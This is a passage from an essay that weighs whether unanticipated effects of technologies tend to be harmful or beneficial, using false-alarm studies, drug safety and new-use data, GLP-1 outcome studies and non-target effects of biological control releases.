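Once people know what happened, they think it was easier to predict than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. In a study with Ruth Beyth, he asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards the students tended to remember giving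 higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told others that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of this group judged the city negligent.

Hindsight makes both harms and benefits look foreseeable, so people leave both off lists of surprises. They probably leave off more harms, because lawyers and journalists search for ignored warnings after a disaster, while few people search the archives for forgotten predictions of benefits. The best protection against this bias is to read dated documents, such as William Clark's 1922 letter about lead dust, alongside the other warnings of the time.

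### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Warnings that proved false are a good test of these biases, because critics of regulation have collected them and others have checked the collection. These critics say that the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to restrict something before scientists have proved it harmful, leads to many needless rules. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, it asked industry for examples and received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly for the second volume, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

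They searched publications for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case as an authentic false alarm only if a regulator had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. A ban or a warning label counted as action, but a decision to do more research did not.

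They looked for evidence first from international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then from national agencies, and then in journal articles if neither had reviewed the subject. They usually rejected the claim that an alarm was false when expert bodies disagreed.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain spruce forests in the eastern United States |
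| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power, where they left out radioactive waste |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| Authentic false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

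The most expensive of the four authentic false alarms was swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease had affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million others. The epidemic never came, but more than 4,100 lawsuits followed the vaccinations, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

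Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, so American law required a warning label from 1977. Scientists later found that the mechanism seems not to operate in humans. Irradiating food kills germs and insects, but American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 after animal studies found adverse effects, and they approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s. By 1981, the World Health Organization had concluded that irradiated food was safe to eat. Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, ruined much of the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture arranged extra planting for 1971, but the blight was mild that year, probably because of the weather.

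Only saccharin and irradiation were false alarms about a technology. The swine flu and corn blight alarms were about diseases. The technology in the swine flu case was the vaccine, which did unexpected harm.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced, because false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that regulators ignored. They also argued that mistaken regulation had some good effects. For example, the swine flu campaign led to a national system for monitoring disease, and doubts about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners.

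### What the 88 cases can prove

Most of the list came from people with a motive to find needless regulation. Fifty-one of the 88 entries cite at least one of four works, and 28 cite *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, published by the American Council on Science and Health, which has taken money from industry. If so few of these critics' own examples are valid, the critics have probably overstated their case.

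But the two sides were partly answering different questions. The American Council on Science and Health said that in some of its cases "a very small risk was exaggerated". Hansen and Tickner would classify such a case as a real risk, and both descriptions could be correct. The categories do not show whether the regulation was worth its cost.

The standards of proof were also uneven. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) replied to an earlier article on the same cases, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that Hansen and colleagues had called some risks real without evidence of actual or potential harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. He seems to have a point, since their 28 real risks include monosodium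 glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration considers generally safe. Proving safety, by contrast, is very difficult. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Cases without such proof went into the undecided group, which is the largest.

Leaving out alarms that never led to regulation makes sense in a study of regulators, but less sense in an estimate of how often warnings are wrong. The MMR scare led to no regulation, but it was false and did harm, because British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. Without the unregulated alarms, four of the 32 cases with a clear verdict on the risk were false, or 12.5%. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false nearly triples the rate, to 15 of 43, or 35%. That is too high, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive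 device that caused serious infections, but it shows how much the result depends on which cases are included.

The comparison with ignored dangers is even weaker because it has no denominator. Nobody counted all the precautionary regulations in force, so we can't tell whether four is a small number. Nobody counted the dangers that regulators had ignored, either. The European Environment Agency reports that five of the 34 case studies in its two volumes describe precautionary action, but the volumes' editors chose those cases for their lessons.

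The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better list, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of his book of the same name. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that the researcher Edward Lawless had collected in the 1970s, and used later research to judge whether the warnings were valid. Eighteen were valid and 13, or 42%, were not. The list was better because Lawless had not selected the warnings for being false and could not have known how the later research would turn out.

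Mazur found no relation between the volume of news coverage and whether a warning was true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from government officials or campaigners. But Mazur's sample of 31 is small, and other people might score the cases differently. Hansen and Tickner took seven of their alleged false alarms from Mazur's book and decided that two, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, were real risks.

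Mazur's figures also bear on the 1925 dispute over leaded petrol. If about four in ten public warnings are false, officials had some reason to doubt Yandell Henderson's warning but much less reason to ignore it.

### Mobile phones since 2013

Some of the 32 undecided cases should be clearer by now. Hansen and Tickner left mobile phones undecided because there was too little research on people who had used them for more than ten years.

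Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues have since reviewed 63 articles on people in 22 countries for the World Health Organization, in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (2024). They estimated that mobile phone users were 1.01 times as likely as other people to develop glioma, a type of brain tumour, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.13. The risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. Brain cancer rates in several countries were also lower than they would have been if the large risks reported in some studies were real. The team concluded with "moderate certainty" that phones probably do not cause brain tumours.

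Kundi and Hutter (2026) disagree in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer*. They point out that brain tumours take around 30 years to develop, so most patients in these studies already had one when they bought a phone. They suggest that phones may make existing tumours grow faster. Faster growth would also produce more tumours at a given age, though perhaps too few for these studies to detect.

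The animal evidence is more divided. In 2018 an American government study reported brain and heart tumours in male rats exposed to high levels of phone radiation. Mevissen and colleagues gave that study great weight in *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (2025), and rated the animal evidence for both kinds of tumour as highly certain. Teams in Korea and Japan later repeated part of the American study. ARPANSA, the Australian radiation safety agency, describes their results in *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026). Each team exposed 70 rats for more than 18 hours a day over two years, at 50 times the Australian limit for the public, and neither found a significant increase in tumours.

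ARPANSA considers this strong evidence of safety, but it is not neutral, since Karipidis works there. It also accepts that 70 rats may be too few to reveal a small increase in a rare cancer. Three critics quoted in Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026) argue that the small numbers and single exposure level biased the studies towards finding no effect.

The question is still officially open. The cancer agency has classed this kind of radiation as "possibly carcinogenic" since 2011 and plans to reassess it by 2029, according to Germany's Competence Centre for Electromagnetic Fields (2026). The American government opened its own inquiry in September 2026 (IFLScience, *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation*, 2026). But the human evidence now probably meets the 67% standard, and France has required shops to display phones'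 radiation levels since 2010, which counts as regulation. Mobile phones could well become the fifth genuine false alarm.

Other undecided cases have moved the opposite way, such as the claim that Teflon causes health problems. In 2023 the cancer agency classed PFOA, a chemical that manufacturers had long used to make Teflon, as carcinogenic to humans. So we can't assume that most undecided cases will turn out to be false alarms, or that most will turn out to be real.

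### Correcting a biased list

If we knew how often harms and benefits made it into the record, we could correct a list by dividing the number of each by its probability of being recorded. Suppose a list contains 60 harmful surprises and 40 beneficial ones (all numbers are invented). If historians record a harm with probability 0.6 and a benefit with probability 0.2, we would estimate 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 harms and 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 benefits. The harmful share falls from 60% to 33%. If we reverse the two probabilities, it rises to 82%.

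| Chance of recording a harm | Chance of recording a benefit | Implied harms | Implied benefits | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 300 | 67 | 82% |

Only the ratio between the two probabilities affects the share. If harms are just one and a half times as likely as benefits to get onto this list, the true share is 50%. The evidence on headlines and hidden harms is far from enough to determine that ratio, so we can learn very little from the original 60%.

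Historians could estimate how many harms they have missed by using a method ecologists use for animals. Suppose one historian finds 30 harms, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The first historian found half of the second's harms, so we can guess that the first found half of all harms, which gives a total of about 60. The same calculation for benefits would estimate the share of benefits that the first historian found. The method assumes that the historians worked independently, but people who write about technology often copy each other's examples, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimated total too low. The method also can't count harms that no historian could find, such as those documented only in records a company has destroyed.

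### What a usable sample needs

A sample needs less correction if it is drawn from a complete list, such as every product of a certain kind that went on sale in a given decade, including those that failed or had no unexpected effects. Researchers must then look equally hard for good and bad effects over the same number of years. If they read court records to find harms, they should also read patents and sales records to find new uses.

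They also need to set the scoring rules before looking at the cases. The rules should state how specific a warning must be, whose knowledge counts and how to treat an effect that is still in dispute. Hansen and Tickner published their criteria so that others could repeat the exercise, but they developed their categories of mistaken false alarms after analysing the cases. Ideally, two people would score each case separately and report how often they disagreed.

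## Drugs: harmful and beneficial surprises after approval

Prescription drugs come closer than any other technology to providing such a sample. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists every drug it approves, whether or not anything surprising happens later, so we know the denominator for a rate of surprises. Each drug goes on sale with a dated label listing its approved use and known side effects, which gives us a record of what people expected. After approval, doctors report new effects, researchers publish them, and the FDA announces any new warnings.

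### Harms discovered after approval

Drugs still have unexpected effects after approval because trials are small and short. Most trials that lead to approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000. A trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only an 18% chance of including even one case. If five million people then take the drug, about 1,000 will have liver failure.

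Lasser, Allen and colleagues, in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (2002), counted safety warnings and withdrawals among the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, leaving out over-the-counter medicines and biologics such as vaccines. They searched 26 annual volumes of a standard reference book for "black box" warnings, which mainly concern risks of death or serious injury, and ignored any that a drug had from the start. Forty-five drugs acquired such a warning and 16 left the market for safety reasons. Five did both, so the total was 56 drugs (10.2%).

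That figure is too low as a forecast, because there had been almost no time for problems to appear with a drug approved in 1999. After allowing for time on the market, Lasser and colleagues estimated that a new drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, and a 4% chance of being withdrawn. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of approval, but half of all the new warnings and withdrawals combined took more than seven.

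Some of these harms were not surprises. Before approval, researchers had already linked alosetron, a bowel drug, to a dangerous inflammation of the colon, and the antibiotic grepafloxacin to heart rhythm changes and possibly to two deaths. The FDA approved both drugs, and both later left the market. The count also includes some discoveries several times. Six of the 45 drugs with new warnings are ACE inhibitors, a family of blood pressure drugs, and all six received the same pregnancy warning in the 1993 edition.

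A later count by Lasser and others, reported in The Hospitalist, covered 748 drugs approved up to 2009. Of these, 15.2% had received boxed warnings and 4.3% had left the market. *How safe are new drugs?* found a similar withdrawal rate in Canada, where 22 of 528 drugs approved between 1990 and 2009 (4.2%) had been withdrawn, 19 of them for safety reasons. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* argues that withdrawals are a poor measure of safety because they are rare and depend partly on other factors. For instance, a company may give up an unprofitable drug at the first sign of trouble but fight to keep a profitable one.

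In 2017 Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues counted a wider range of safety problems. They followed 222 drugs and biologics approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of 11.7 years, and found at least one new safety problem in 71 of them (32%). There were 123 problems in total, which Janet Fricker, writing for the cancer news site ecancer, breaks down into three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 public alerts called safety communications. Lasser and colleagues did not count such alerts, so the higher percentage doesn't show that newer drugs are more dangerous.

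In a more recent count, the share of drugs with safety problems after approval depends heavily on what counts as a problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Thirty-six (69%) later had some safety action, usually an addition to the ordinary warnings on the label. Only six (12%) received a new boxed warning, and two (4%) left the market for safety reasons.

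Harms can also take a long time to be discovered. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a worldwide review, found that for products launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first report of harm and ten years to withdrawal. Reports came sooner for recent products. That may reflect better monitoring, but a drug launched ten years ago can't yet have been withdrawn for a harm that takes 20 years to appear.

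### New uses

Some drugs also turn out to have unexpected benefits after approval. The Los Angeles Times' *Doctors Should Prescribe Tried-and-True Over New Drugs*, a report on Lasser's study, included a response that cholesterol-lowering drugs had shown "significant additional benefits" once on the market.

Harold DeMonaco, Ayfer Ali and Eric von Hippel published the best-known count of new uses in 2006. They took 29 drugs that the FDA had approved in 1998 and searched the medical literature and patents for new uses reported over the next five years. They found 143, or about five per drug. They then asked the people who first reported each use whether the idea had been theirs. Practising doctors had discovered 82 of the uses (57%) independently of company or university researchers. This fits Rosenberg's view that inventors are not especially good at seeing what their inventions can be used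 for.

But a new use isn't necessarily a benefit. David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford found that 21% of a sample of American prescriptions from 2001 were for unapproved uses, and they found little or no scientific support for about three-quarters of those (Dartmouth Medical School, *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA*, 2006). Some new uses are harmful. The FDA approved cisapride for adults with night-time heartburn, and after paediatricians began giving it to babies with reflux, 24 of the babies reportedly died.

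Regulators' decisions give a stricter count of new uses. Bo Wang and Aaron Kesselheim found that the FDA approved 295 additions to the uses of existing drugs between 2005 and 2014. Only 136 of these were new indications, while the rest changed how patients used a drug or extended it to children. But this count misses some real benefits that never reach the regulator, because companies rarely pay for trials of a drug whose patent is about to expire. Not all 136 were surprises either, since a company that gets a cancer drug approved for one tumour has often planned from the beginning to test it on others.

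### Looking for both at once

The counts of harms and of new uses come from different drugs, years and methods. A better design would follow one group of patients, track many possible outcomes and see which improved and which got worse. Xie, Choi and Al-Aly (2025) did this in *Mapping the effectiveness and risks of GLP-1 receptor agonists*. These drugs, which include semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that stimulates insulin release and reduces appetite. The FDA approved the first of them in 2005, for diabetes.

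The researchers used the records of American veterans with diabetes. They compared 215,970 people who started a GLP-1 drug with people who started one of three other kinds of diabetes drug, and with about 1.2 million who continued their existing treatment ("usual care"). They followed the patients for a median of 3.7 years and checked 175 health outcomes. Testing so many outcomes produces some apparent effects by chance, so they applied a statistical correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. The last column is the number of outcomes with higher risk divided by the number with either higher or lower risk.

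| GLP-1 users compared with | Lower risk | Higher risk | No clear difference | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 42 | 19 | 114 | 31% |
| New users of sulfonylureas | 23 | 14 | 138 | 38% |
| New users of DPP-4 inhibitors | 30 | 13 | 132 | 30% |
| New users of SGLT2 inhibitors | 20 | 29 | 126 | 59% |
| An equal mix of the three | 34 | 17 | 124 | 33% |

The harmful share is about a third in four of the comparisons and well over half in the fifth, which compares GLP-1 drugs with SGLT2 inhibitors. SGLT2 inhibitors have large benefits, so GLP-1 drugs look worse beside them. SGLT2 inhibitors also put sugar into the urine, which encourages genital infections. GLP-1 users had fewer fungal infections and less genital inflammation in that comparison, but these apparent benefits probably reflect the side effects of SGLT2 inhibitors.

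Comparing with usual care comes closest to showing what happens when a patient adds the drug, but it is also the comparison most open to confounding, meaning the groups may differ in other ways that affect their health. Xie and colleagues weighted the groups to make them similar on a long list of recorded characteristics. As a check, they compared injuries in traffic accidents, which the drugs should not affect, and found no difference. That is reassuring about some biases but not all. The largest reductions in risk were for shock, inhaling food or vomit into the lungs, liver failure, respiratory failure and cardiac arrest. These are mostly emergencies in people who are already very ill, so we might see the same pattern if doctors avoided giving an appetite-reducing drug to their frailest patients.

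The outcomes also overlap. Pneumonia, bacterial infection and respiratory failure can all be part of one illness, and five of the 19 increased risks are problems of the joints, bones or tendons. And a simple count ignores severity, so it gives haemorrhoids the same weight as cardiac arrest.

### Which effects were expected?

Many of the 61 effects in the usual-care comparison were already expected by 2025. The biochemist Stephen O'Rahilly, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Use of GLP-1 analogue drugs is associated with benefits but also health* (2025), said these included the benefits for the heart, circulation and most kidney diseases, as well as the digestive troubles. He thought the low blood pressure and kidney stones probably came from patients losing fluid. The joint pain surprised him most, though it might simply have come from people moving more after they lost weight.

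We can make a rough correction by removing the effects that O'Rahilly expected: eight digestive complaints from the harms, and 12 heart and circulatory conditions and two kidney conditions from the benefits. That leaves 11 harms and 28 benefits, so 28% of the remaining effects are harmful. In this case, removing the expected effects changes the proportion only a little, although someone else might sort them differently.

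The result also depends on the date from which we judge. *Study identifies benefits, risks linked to popular weight-loss drugs*, from WashU, the study's own university, called the possible harm to the pancreas and kidneys novel. But in 2007 the FDA had warned about pancreatitis in users of the first GLP-1 drug. Hardly anyone in 2005 expected a diabetes drug to reduce drinking, but by 2025 other researchers had reported that it might. If we judge from the first approval rather than from 2025, more of the effects in the study were unanticipated, including both harms and benefits.

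A second search found a less favourable balance of benefits and harms. The preprint *Phenome-Wide Risk Evaluation of GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use in Type 2 Diabetes* (Vashisht, Dhruva and colleagues, 2025) compared new users of GLP-1 drugs with new users of the same three alternatives at five University of California medical centres. Of 239 outcomes, 32 were less common with GLP-1 drugs in at least one comparison and 25 were more common, so 44% of the differences were harmful. After stricter checks, 18 benefits and 10 harms remained, which lowered the harmful share to 36%. One result suggests that confounding is still a problem. GLP-1 users developed heart failure a third less often than users of SGLT2 inhibitors, even though trials have shown that SGLT2 inhibitors are very good at preventing it. Doctors prefer SGLT2 inhibitors for patients with weak hearts, which probably explains the result.

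### What trials have found since

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the drug. In *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Noncardiometabolic Outcomes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 analyses covering 1,751 trials in total, looking only at effects beyond weight, blood sugar, the heart and the kidneys. The odds of vomiting were 2.8 times as high with the drugs. The odds of a serious infection were 11% lower, and the reviewers rated this evidence as convincing, which supports one of the less expected benefits in the veterans' records. They considered most other possible effects uncertain, including less dementia and more pancreatitis.

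Alzheimer's disease has been the biggest disappointment for GLP-1 drugs. In the veterans' study, GLP-1 users were 12% less likely to develop it than people on usual care, and several earlier studies of patient records had also found less dementia. The evoke and evoke+ trials then gave semaglutide or a placebo to 3,808 people with early-stage Alzheimer's. *GLP-1 receptor agonists as potential disease-modifying agents in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease* reports that after two years, both groups in evoke had worsened by 2.3 points on an 18-point scale of decline. In evoke+, the semaglutide group had worsened by 2.2 points and the placebo group by 2.1. The confidence intervals rule out a benefit of more than about a third of a point.

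*AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* calls this the "most consequential recent falsification" of a prominent idea for reusing a drug against the disease. That is fair for treatment, but the patient records concerned who develops dementia, while the trials enrolled people who already had Alzheimer's. Mecca (2026), in *Considering evoke and evoke+ outcomes for future Alzheimer's disease drug development*, adds that few participants had diabetes-related inflammation or diseased blood vessels in the brain, and that little semaglutide gets into the brain. The drug might therefore still prevent dementia in people with diabetes, though I now think it probably has little effect. Patient records also suggested that metformin, another diabetes drug, prevented cancer, but trials showed that it did not.

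Semaglutide looks more promising as a treatment for alcohol use disorder. In 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues reported that, in a trial of 48 adults with the disorder, the drug reduced craving and the amount people drank on drinking days, but not the number of days they drank. The same year, the European Medicines Agency concluded that semaglutide can cause sudden loss of vision by damaging the optic nerve, in up to one user in 10,000. The veterans' study could hardly have found this harm, since none of its 12 categories of illness covered the eyes.

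### Thalidomide and sildenafil

The same drug can have both unexpected harms and unexpected benefits. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in 1961, it had caused severe birth defects, especially of the arms and legs, in about 10,000 children. A few years later Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it to leprosy patients who could not sleep and found that it cleared a painful inflammation of their skin.

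Thalidomide's use against cancer came partly from research into the birth defects it caused. Robert D'Amato and colleagues suspected that the drug caused them by stopping blood vessels from growing, and in 1994 they showed that it stopped vessel growth in rabbits. Tumours need blood vessels too, so doctors tried thalidomide on multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In 1999 Seema Singhal and colleagues reported that about a third of 84 patients had responded, most of them after several other treatments had failed. Later research found that the drug attacks myeloma mainly in a different way, so the reasoning that led doctors to try it was partly wrong.

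Thalidomide caused one of the worst drug disasters in history, but the counts described above would misleadingly show it as a beneficial surprise. The FDA first approved it in 1998, for leprosy, with a boxed warning about birth defects. By Lasser's rules, those birth defects are therefore not a harm discovered after approval, whereas the myeloma treatment, which the FDA approved in 2006, is a benefit discovered after approval.

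Sildenafil (Viagra) has had milder surprises since its approval for erectile dysfunction, a use Pfizer discovered during trials. Doctors found that it also lowers dangerously high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and the FDA approved that use in 2005. Dutch researchers then hoped it would help babies who were growing too slowly in the womb, but stopped their trial in 2018. Sixteen newborns in the sildenafil group had developed high pressure in the lungs, the condition the drug treats in adults, compared with four in the placebo group.

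### Estimating the harmful share

Combining separate counts of safety problems and new uses reveals almost nothing about whether surprises after approval are mostly harmful or mostly beneficial. Downing's team found 123 safety problems among 222 drugs, or 0.55 per drug, and DeMonaco's found 143 new uses among 29 drugs, or 4.9 per drug. If we combine these rates, about 10% of the surprises are harmful. But the FDA had reviewed each safety problem, whereas anyone can report a new use. Nobody knows what fraction of the reported uses help patients, and if only one in ten does, the harmful share is 53%.

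The GLP-1 studies are better evidence because they applied the same test to good and bad effects. In most of their comparisons, 30% to 45% of the detected effects were harmful. However, the studies cover only one family of drugs, which researchers chose because it was so successful. A drug that disappointed its users would not have had hundreds of thousands of patients to follow, and the share of its effects that were harmful might well be higher.

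Other evidence on drugs comes from people who were looking for either harms or benefits. Regulators look mainly for harms. When some GLP-1 users reported suicidal thoughts, the European Medicines Agency investigated and found no evidence that the drugs were responsible. No agency has a similar duty to follow up reports of patients who feel unexpectedly well. But even most harms may go unreported, since Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of harmful reactions reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system. Companies look for new uses, but mainly for profitable ones. We can't measure how far these biases offset each other.

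Trials also remove many of the worst drugs before approval, so counts of harm from approved drugs leave them out. In 2014 Michael Hay and colleagues estimated that only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is ever approved. In Richard Harrison's review of drugs that failed in the later stages of testing between 2013 and 2015, safety accounted for about a quarter of the failures for which companies gave a reason. If the same fraction holds at every stage, trials reject about 22 drugs as unsafe for every ten that go on sale. On Lasser's estimate, two of those ten will later receive a boxed warning or leave the market. Trials would then catch most of the seriously harmful drugs before approval, and the harmful share would be much higher among all drugs tried than among those on sale.

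Screening also loses some benefits. Pfizer, for example, could easily have abandoned sildenafil when it failed to treat angina. But regulators and ethics committees stop trials because patients are being hurt, never to prevent an unexpected benefit, so screening should still reduce harms more than benefits.

A harmful share of about a third therefore describes drugs that have passed years of tests and that a regulator can still order off the market. It is a poor guide to technologies without such checks, and how far AI has them is a separate question. Thalidomide is closer to an unscreened technology, because West Germany did not require companies to prove a drug was safe before selling it.

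## Biological control: effects on species that were not the target

In biological control, people release a living enemy of a pest, such as a predator, a parasite or a disease, and let it reproduce and spread. In the classical form, the pest is usually a foreign species that arrived without its natural enemies. Biologists search its home region for an enemy, which they call an agent, and release it where the pest has become a problem. A small release can be enough because the agent's descendants keep multiplying and spreading. This also makes a mistake very hard to undo, because nobody can recall an established insect the way a regulator can order a drug off the market.

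Biologists have compiled lists of biological control releases going back to the nineteenth century, including many that failed, so we know the total number roughly as well as we do for drugs. The released organisms also act on their own, so they are more comparable to AI agents than drugs are.

### Well-known failures and successes

The cane toads that failed to control the beetles in Australia's sugar cane also greatly harmed native animals. Sugar industry researchers in Queensland had imported about a hundred toads from Hawaii in 1935. The toads are poisonous, and native predators that ate them died. Northern quolls (cat-sized marsupials) and large monitor lizards became much rarer as the toads spread across northern Australia. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned soon after the first release that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. He seems to have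 worried mainly about what the toads would eat, rather than the danger to predators that ate them. The federal government banned further releases but relented after some months.

The rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail from Florida, was introduced to Hawaii in 1955 and to the Polynesian island of Moorea in 1977 to control the giant African snail. It ate native snails instead. By the late 1980s, biologists could find none of Moorea's seven native species of *Partula* tree snail in the wild.

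The Compsilura fly, whose larvae grow inside caterpillars and kill them, was introduced to New England in 1906 to control the gypsy moth. Hajek, Hurley and colleagues (2016), in *Exotic biological control agents*, report that it attacks at least 200 species of native butterflies and moths and has reduced the numbers of some. They describe its control of a second foreign pest, the brown-tail moth, as accidental, but the programme that introduced the fly was looking for enemies of both moths, so this benefit was hardly unexpected. George Boettner and colleagues (2000) put 500 caterpillars of the cecropia, a giant silk moth, on trees in Massachusetts, and none survived to spin a cocoon. Among younger caterpillars in a companion test, the fly caused about four in five deaths.

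The toad, the snail and the fly all attack many species. According to Hajek and colleagues, early practitioners often considered this an advantage because such an agent could live on other prey when the pest was scarce.

The successes are at least as impressive. By the mid-1920s, prickly pear cactus from the Americas covered some 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. In 1926 scientists began releasing an Argentine moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the cactus pads, and within about seven years it had destroyed most of the infestation. In Africa, the cassava mealybug arrived from South America in the early 1970s and threatened a staple food across much of the continent. In 1981 biologists released a parasitic wasp from Paraguay, which brought the mealybug under control in most places. Jürgen Zeddies and colleagues estimated in 2001 that the programme would return about $200 for every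 dollar spent if cassava was valued at world market prices, and $370 to $740 at African prices. The ratio depends heavily on how much cassava people would have lost without the wasp, but even a tenth of it would be an excellent return. These benefits were the purpose of the releases, so they do not count as unanticipated.

### The cactus moth reaches Florida

The moth that had cleared Australia's prickly pear was later introduced to other countries. In 1957 officials released it in the Caribbean to control native prickly pears that farmers regarded as weeds. By 1989 it had reached Florida. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, think it either spread there by itself or arrived on cactus plants that nurseries had imported from the Dominican Republic. It now threatens several of Florida's native cacti, one of them critically endangered, and has moved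 along the Gulf coast towards the American southwest and Mexico, which have many more cactus species.

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, report that biologists have started looking for an agent to control the moth. Mexico had eradicated it from two small islands by 2009, so removal is possible if someone finds a colony early enough. The damage may also be uneven. A survey of Nevis and St Kitts fifty years after the release found no extinctions.

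The moth still controls prickly pear where people wanted it to, so this was not a revenge effect. Hinz and colleagues argue that its spread to the United States should have been obvious in advance. They may be right, but more than thirty years passed between the release and the first moth in Florida, and the officials of 1957 were thinking about pasture on their own islands. Some counts of harmful biological control omit the case because nobody deliberately released the moth in the United States. That seems wrong for our purpose, because if an agent can spread by itself, its spread is one of the consequences of releasing it.

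### How many releases, and how many caused harm

The BIOCAT database lists 6,158 introductions of insects to control other insects, made in 148 countries up to 2010. The agent established a lasting population in 2,007 of them (32.6%), and 620 (10.1%) led to satisfactory control of the pest. In most releases, therefore, the agent died out without anyone having to remove it. The compilers warn that people are more likely to publish successes than failures and sometimes overstate them. An earlier edition also gave the number of pest species controlled as 421, more than twice the true figure. The 421 was apparently a count of control programmes, not species, and nobody seems to have noticed the error for more than twenty years.

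BIOCAT doesn't record harm to other species. The best counts of such harm cover agents released against weeds. Hinz and colleagues found that 60 of 457 such agents (13.1%) had attacked plants other than their target weeds, not counting attacks on the weeds' invasive relatives. They separated three kinds of attack. In collateral damage, a swarm of insects uses up the weed and then feeds on unrelated plants for a few days or weeks. In spillover, the agent feeds and may breed on relatives of the weed, but only while the weed is nearby. In sustained attack, the kind most likely to make a species decline, the agent can live on the other plant indefinitely.

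| Weed agents and releases | Up to 1960 | 1991–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that attacked another plant | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Releases that led to such an attack | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Agents that caused sustained attack | 12% | 1% |

The fall in the first row could just about be chance, but the falls in the other two are statistically significant.

Suckling and Sforza graded the damage in each case on a five-step scale from "minimal", where an insect occasionally nibbles a plant, to "massive", where the plant's population collapses. Of 512 agents used against weeds, 39 had caused only minimal or minor damage to plants that were not the target. Four others (0.8%), the cactus moth and three beetles that attack North American thistles, had reduced or threatened to reduce whole populations of such plants.

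That percentage somewhat understates the danger from an agent that survives, because the 512 include agents that never established. In New Zealand, about 36% of weed agents failed to establish. If the same share failed everywhere, the four came from about 328 established agents, a rate of 1.2%.

### How many releases did anyone check?

The larger problem is that these counts include only the harm that someone noticed. New Zealand was the only country for which Hinz and colleagues could find how many agents had been systematically surveyed, and there it was 33 of 50. Eight agents in New Zealand attack plants other than their targets, which is 16% of all the agents but 24% of those surveyed. If the other 17 are similar, about four more are doing so undetected. The unsurveyed agents may be safer, though, since biologists have more reason to survey an agent they suspect.

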